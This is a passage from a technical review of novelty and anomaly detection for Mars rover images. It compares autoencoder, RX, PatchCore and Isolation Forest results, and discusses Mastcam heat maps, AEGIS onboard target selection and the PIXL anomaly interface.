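In October 2022 Stefanuk and Skonieczny reported a variational autoencoder with an ROC AUC of 0.70. They describe this as an improvement of more than 7% over the previous state of the art, the best 2020 autoencoder, which scored 0.65. An ordinary autoencoder compresses a crop to a fixed set of numbers. A variational autoencoder compresses it to a range of likely values, then rebuilds the crop from a sample drawn from that range. A penalty during training keeps the ranges close to a standard bell curve.

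Their ordinary autoencoder, a deeper version of the 2020 network, already scored 0.68, so the variational design accounts for less than half of that gain. Both autoencoders scored below the 0.72 that the researchers quote for RX. They left RX out of the comparison because they also wanted methods for three-colour images from the Moon and did not consider RX suitable for those.

The variational autoencoder has a clearer advantage on individual kinds of novelty. The scores in this table come from Stefanuk and Skonieczny, and the counts come from Howard and colleagues.

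| Kind of novelty | Crops | Ordinary autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushed spot | 111 | 0.857 | 0.743 |
| Dump pile | 93 | 0.752 | 0.666 |
| Broken rock | 76 | 0.521 | 0.719 |
| Drill hole | 62 | 0.751 | 0.640 |
| Meteorite | 34 | 0.549 | 0.619 |
| Vein | 30 | 0.416 | 0.692 |
| Float rock | 18 | 0.571 | 0.660 |
| Bedrock | 11 | 0.443 | 0.581 |

With all eight kinds weighted equally, the ordinary autoencoder averages 0.61 and the variational one 0.67, a much wider gap than in the overall scores. Across the four natural kinds, weighted by count, the ordinary autoencoder averages 0.50, no better than guessing, and the variational one 0.65.

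The ordinary autoencoder did better than the variational one among the highest-ranked crops. Of its top 128, 88% were novel, compared with about half of the whole test set. Stefanuk and Skonieczny write in one sentence that these selections captured 88% of the novelties, but their figures imply about 113 of 430, or 26%. They recommend the ordinary version for choosing which images a rover should send first, and the variational one for screening images that have already reached Earth.

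The variational autoencoder's reconstructions were blurrier, with about twice the squared error on validation images (0.58 against 0.28). Fine details such as the ring around the calibration target disappeared. Stefanuk and Skonieczny argue that a detector does not need to rebuild typical images well, as long as it rebuilds them better than novel ones. That is reasonable for ranking images, but not enough for explaining the ranking. Ordinary details that the network blurs show up in the error map along with the novel feature, so a change that improves detection could make the map harder to read. Stefanuk and Skonieczny show error maps but do not report testing them with people.

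RX does well on meteorites and poorly on veins, which suggests combining it with a method that considers a pixel's surroundings. *An Improved Deep Novel Target Detection Method for Mars Rover Multispectral Imagery*, published in a Wuhan University journal, takes a similar approach. It uses a convolutional autoencoder to extract features and reconstruct typical terrain, then uses the Mahalanobis distance to separate novel targets from that background. The abstract reports better accuracy and visual interpretation than RX, PCA, an autoencoder and a GAN, with steadier results across different kinds of novelty. It gives no figures and mentions no test with users.

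In 2026 researchers at the University of Padova reported a higher score in *VAD4Space*, using only three colour channels. Their best method, PatchCore, uses a network pretrained on ordinary photographs to extract features from typical image patches. It stores these features and scores a new patch by how far its features are from the nearest stored ones. PatchCore reached an ROC AUC of 0.81, which the researchers compare with 0.705 for what they call the best 2020 baseline, an autoencoder trained on squared error. Stefanuk and Skonieczny quote different figures from the 2020 paper, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but 0.81 is higher than all of them.

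PatchCore's lead depended on clean training data. When the Padova team let novel crops make up 5% of the training set, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.40, because new examples of a novel feature now had close matches in the stored patches. PaDiM, a related method that summarises typical patches statistically instead of storing them, fell only from 0.73 to 0.71. The test may exaggerate PatchCore's problem, because the 430 novel crops came from only 237 marked regions, and some of the contaminating crops may have shown the same features as the test crops. A working system would still face some version of the problem, since someone would have to check every image to keep novel features out of the typical set.

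The Padova researchers present their anomaly maps as useful guidance for planners, but they judged the maps by eye. They found the maps less precise on Mars images than on images of lunar craters, and suggest this is because drill holes, veins and broken rock often fill the whole crop.

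## Use in rover operations and onboard targeting, 2020–2026

The 2020 comparison measured how well each detector separated novel crops from typical ones, but planners need to know which images to open first and where to look in them. To help them, Horton and colleagues built a heat map of novelty for each multispectral sequence and a score for sorting the sequences in 2021. They designed both for MSLWEB, the internal tool that the Mastcam team uses to track new images.

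### Heat maps for the Mastcam team

Horton and colleagues chose pixel-wise RX, even though other methods had beaten it in 2020 on several kinds of novelty. They pointed out that those results came from scores for whole crops, which show little about how well a method marks particular pixels. They also found RX's output, a heat map that shows each pixel's score as a colour, simpler to interpret.

They also wanted help finding features that planners would otherwise miss. A large vein or a broken rock is visible in an ordinary colour picture, so flagging it saves little time. Unusual spectra are harder to spot because an analyst has to compare images taken through several filters.

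Horton and colleagues used about 900 sequences from both Mastcam cameras as the background, leaving out those that showed the calibration target. They did not remove novel features first. At roughly 14,000 pixels per thumbnail, the background contains more than 12 million spectra, so a few odd rocks barely change its mean or covariance, and the team does not have to assemble a clean training set. They also built versions that divide each band by the overall brightness of the scene to reduce the effect of light and shade.

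The maps clearly marked a broken rock, a set of veins and a dump pile. RX had done worse than chance on vein crops in 2020, but on a map even a thin vein can stand out as a bright line. This example was a single chosen image.

The most useful example is a faint ring around a rock near the top of one thumbnail. People could easily overlook it because it is almost invisible in the colour image and faint at 867 and 1,012 nanometres, but RX combines all six bands, and the ring shows up in the heat map. Members of the science team suspect that the ring is a thin layer of brighter dust along the rock's edge, so RX probably had not found a new kind of rock.

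### Sorting by the highest score

To sort the sequences, Horton and colleagues reduced each map to its maximum score, because the mean, like SAMMIE's average error, hides small features. Suppose 20 pixels in a thumbnail score 200 and the other 13,980 average 6, the average RX score of the background when there are six bands. The mean for the whole image is only about 6.3, so an image that scores about 6.5 throughout would rank above it if they were sorted by mean. The maximum for the thumbnail is 200, which would rank it first of the two.

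The drawback is that a single extreme pixel can now put an image at the top of the list. In the highest-ranked sequences, that pixel usually showed part of the rover. Moving shadows also scored highly because Mastcam takes its filter images one after another. A pixel at a shadow's edge may be sunlit in one band and dark in the next, which gives it a spectrum no rock has. Sky and sand filled most of the lowest-ranked sequences.

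A heat map makes these errors easy to dismiss, because an analyst can see that the bright patch lies on the rover or along a shadow. With only the score, the analyst would have to search the whole image for a cause. But opening and rejecting each image still takes time, and a ranking that puts rover parts first doesn't help the analyst choose which images to open. Horton and colleagues suggested masking the rover, reducing the effect of shadows and trying other ways to sort the images, such as by the variance of their scores. Sorting by variance alone would not solve the problem, because a rover part surrounded by ordinary ground also raises the variance.

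### What the maps should do for planners

Several claims support showing planners a map, and some have better evidence than others. One claim is that a map directs attention to things people would miss. The ring illustrates this, but the researchers picked that example themselves and did not ask planners to look for the ring with and without the map.

A map should also let a scientist check the reason for a detection. An RX heat map only partly does this, because it doesn't show the wavelengths. For the ring, someone still had to look at the separate filters, and the science team used its own knowledge to explain the ring as dust.

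The claim that maps expose false alarms has better support, since Horton and colleagues could see that their top-ranked sequences ranked high because of rover parts and shadows. However, they were developing the system rather than planning a sol under time pressure.

Nobody tested whether planners trust the maps. A useful test would measure whether planners accept correct detections more often than false ones, because a map that made both more convincing could do harm.

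Horton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure time saved. They propose giving operations staff Mastcam sequences to analyse with and without the novelty products, and recording how quickly they find novel features and each case where the system highlights something they do not consider novel. Such a trial would need different sequences in the two conditions, or two groups of staff, so that people do not rely on memory of what they found the first time. It would also have to count the features staff miss, to check that they do not overlook more when they work faster.

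They also propose having people and the program rank the same sequences, then comparing the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. This would show whether the program's ranking reflects the staff's priorities, but it would lower the program's score for ranking an image like the one with the ring highly if the staff had overlooked what was in it.

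Sources differ on how far the system was adopted in operations. In a 2020 presentation on their JPL project, Wagstaff and colleagues list novelty detection as "deployed" for Curiosity's operational planning. The 2021 paper describes connecting the system to MSLWEB as future work that needs "a strong justification", because staff already rely on that tool. The 2020 wording may refer to software that could process new images, since two members of the Mastcam team had advised on its interface. *Novelty-guided onboard targeting and tactical planning for Mars rovers* (Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues, May 2021) still discusses evaluating the system for use on the mission.

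The same 2020 presentation gives more detail about a service for NASA's public image archive, the Planetary Data System. A user specifies an instrument, a set of background images and a new image, and the service returns a novelty score. RX needed less computation there than the autoencoder did.

### Choosing a target without a person

After a drive, Curiosity often has hours of usable daylight before anyone on Earth has seen its new surroundings. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) uses this time to choose targets for ChemCam's laser, so no one can inspect a map before the laser fires.

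AEGIS starts with an image from the navigation cameras (Navcam). A program called Rockster traces edges and joins them into outlines of possible targets. AEGIS then measures properties such as size, shape and brightness, removes unsuitable targets and ranks the rest by how well they match a profile set by the science team. According to JPL, AEGIS selected the preferred material more than 93% of the time in its first year on Curiosity, compared with about 24% expected from pointing the laser blindly.

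The profile can describe only what the team already wants. Francis, Estlin and colleagues explain in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (2024) that Perseverance's default profile favours light-toned outcrop. A dark meteorite on that outcrop would probably rank low.

Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers*, proposed also ranking the same candidates by novelty. After a drive, the rover could observe one target that matches the profile and one that looks new. If it had time for only one, it would choose the novel target over the usual one when the novelty score passed a set threshold.

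Isolation Forest was one of two methods they tested that were new to this line of work. It cuts the data repeatedly, each time at a random value of a random feature, and counts the cuts needed to separate an item from the rest. Suppose one target has a brightness of 250 and all the others lie between 80 and 120. A random cut between 80 and 250 has a 76% chance of separating the bright target from the others immediately. The method repeats the process 100 times and averages the counts, and a low average means high novelty.

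Local RX compares each pixel with a ring of 16 pixels around it. In a grey image, which has one band, the RX formula reduces to (x − μ)² / σ², where x is the pixel's value and μ and σ are the ring's mean and standard deviation. If the ring has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, a vein pixel with a value of 130 scores 36. The method averages the pixel scores over the target's image.

Raymond Francis, a member of both the research team and the AEGIS team, marked 108 targets from sols 1343 to 1703 as novel, including dark material, light veins, rough textures and plates of eroded layers. The test used the 28 sols with at least one novel target and counted how many of each method's top two choices for each sol Francis had marked. Two of these sols had only one novel target, so the maximum score was 54. AEGIS scored 23 and random selection averaged 14.5.

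| Method | Raw pixels | Brightness statistics | Brightness and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 27 | 23 | 34 |
| Local RX | 33 | – | – |
| DEMUD | 32 | 29 | 26 |
| PCA | 32 | 25 | 31 |
| RX | – | 21 | 32 |

With its best set of features, every novelty method clearly beat AEGIS, which has a different purpose. The five methods' best scores differ by only two targets, so their ranking means little. The choice of features mattered more than the choice of method. With brightness statistics, the Isolation Forest only equalled AEGIS, and RX scored below it. Wagstaff and colleagues chose the best features using the test itself, so the top scores are probably somewhat too high.

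Local RX did well in the test even though it uses no images from earlier sols, and so would score the hundredth vein as highly as the first. This suggests that many of the targets Francis marked also contrasted strongly with their surroundings. The test therefore gives little evidence that comparing new images with earlier ones helps.

Other small tests produced different rankings of the methods. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Methodologies for Novelty-based Target Selection*, an early version with three scenarios, reported that Local RX did best, followed by DEMUD and AEGIS. *Domain-Agnostic Outlier Ranking Algorithms* (Kerner, Rebbapragada and colleagues, 2022) ranked 58 targets, nine of them novel, from ten sols. The Isolation Forest found five of the novel targets in its first nine choices, DEMUD and PCA each found four, and Local RX found three. All used raw pixels, the input with which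 the Isolation Forest had come last in 2020. Three of the ten sols had also been in the 2020 test, so the two tests were not fully independent.

These tests don't measure how well a threshold would work when nothing new is in view. A ranking always puts some target first, and all 28 sols in the main test had something novel to find. To set a threshold, the team would also need to know how often ordinary scenes would exceed it.

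### Where novelty and usefulness part

The methods sometimes disagreed with Francis even when they chose something novel. On sol 1685, several methods chose a rock with the same plate-like layers as two targets that Francis had marked. This rock was also novel, but it was a poor use of a measurement because it was farther away and partly covered by sand, which the laser would probably have hit.

On sol 1400, the methods favoured several candidates that Rockster had made by merging separate rocks into one outline. The merged shapes had unusual measurements, although the rocks themselves may have been ordinary. A planner could have rejected these outlines, but on the rover the laser would have fired before anyone saw them. The rover sends back the image, the outlines and the profile, so the team can work out later why AEGIS chose a target. A novelty system could also return its scores, which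 might help the team improve it but could not recover the lost laser measurement.

A ranking also cannot select a target that Rockster has missed. In a 2021 follow-up, *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images*, Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues ran the methods on pairs of grey Navcam and colour Mastcam images of the same features. One pair showed two large, dark meteorites, Lebanon and Littleton. None of the top choices in the grey image fell on the meteorites, but all of them did in the colour image, which was taken three sols later.

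This is at least partly because Rockster had not outlined the meteorites in the grey image, where even people find them hard to see. The result suggests that colour can help find candidates, but it does not show that colour improves the ranking. To test that, Kerner and colleagues would need scenes in which Rockster outlines the novel feature in both the grey and colour images. In their other pair, which showed prominent veins, Rockster found similar candidates in both images, and every method except the Isolation Forest chose targets on the veins. Perseverance's navigation cameras already record colour, so a similar system there would not need images from another camera.

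### Use since 2021

No published account appears to describe planners routinely using the Mastcam heat maps, or a rover choosing a target based on its novelty. In 2022 Kerner and colleagues said they planned to bring their ranking software into the workflow of the Mars scientists they had worked with.

AEGIS has become routine. According to JPL, it had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance by 11 May 2026. Francis and colleagues report that Perseverance's SuperCam instrument measured 56 targets chosen by people and 56 chosen by AEGIS during one 83-sol drive campaign. JPL's list of AEGIS developments includes changes to where the camera points and what type of target to seek, but not novelty ranking.

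Matching a profile has also led to surprises. A target AEGIS chose for Curiosity had the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had ever measured, and one it chose for Perseverance provided SuperCam's first detection of silica-rich material from an ancient hydrothermal system. Both discoveries came from measurements made after AEGIS had chosen the target. Novelty ranking could add to such finds when a rock with an unusual composition also looks unusual, but it would not help if the rock looks like its neighbours.

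Other AI systems help plan rover routes and schedules but do not identify novel rocks. NASA (2026) describes two demonstrations of generative AI in planning Perseverance's routes, the second on 10 December 2025. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, October 2026) describes an onboard planner that adjusts the rover's schedule to waste less time and energy.

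The closest example of an interpretable detector in daily use comes from another team and another instrument, PIXL, on Perseverance's arm. PIXL directs X-rays at a rock, and two detectors record the spectrum that comes back. Crystals can scatter the X-rays and add an extra peak to the spectrum, usually in only one detector. *Lessons from the Development of an Anomaly Detection Interface* (2023) describes a program that looks for such peaks by testing whether the two detectors differ within a narrow energy range. Scientists can view each peak, see where it lies on the rock and overrule the program.

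The tool's developers report that more than 97 scientists use it daily. On the team's discussion board, they counted 39 cases where it supported geological interpretations that would not otherwise have been easy to see, and 28 where it helped detect errors. This is stronger evidence of practical value than any published for the Mastcam maps, but the developers did not compare these results with similar work done without the tool.

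Scientists also helped improve the detector by inspecting its output. When one reviewed high-scoring examples from an early version, some turned out to be effects of a rough rock surface, so the developers added a separate test for roughness. This supports the claim that readable output exposes false alarms, and the reader in this case was an intended user.

Scientists described in advance the phenomena that the PIXL program should find, so it can give a physical reason for each detection but cannot reliably find kinds of anomaly that no one has described. The developers had considered autoencoders but had no clean set of typical spectra to train them on, and thought that scientists could learn too little about the cause of an unusual pattern from the pattern alone. The Mastcam methods, by contrast, can flag something no one expected, but scientists must then work out what it is.

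Recent research still presents explanations as an aid to operators. *ARTPS* (2025), which proposes a system for ranking rover targets, lists explainable output "for operator trust" among its design goals. *VAD4Space*, by researchers in Padova, makes a similar case for its anomaly maps but does not test them with operators.

They also describe their detectors as suitable for use on a rover, but ran them on a 3.7-gigahertz desktop processor. Curiosity's processor runs at 133 megahertz, with 16 megabytes of memory available for AEGIS. PatchCore, their most accurate method on the Mars images, needs 17.4 megabytes for its model and stored features alone. PaDiM needs 10.7 megabytes, which would fit but leave little room for the rest of AEGIS.
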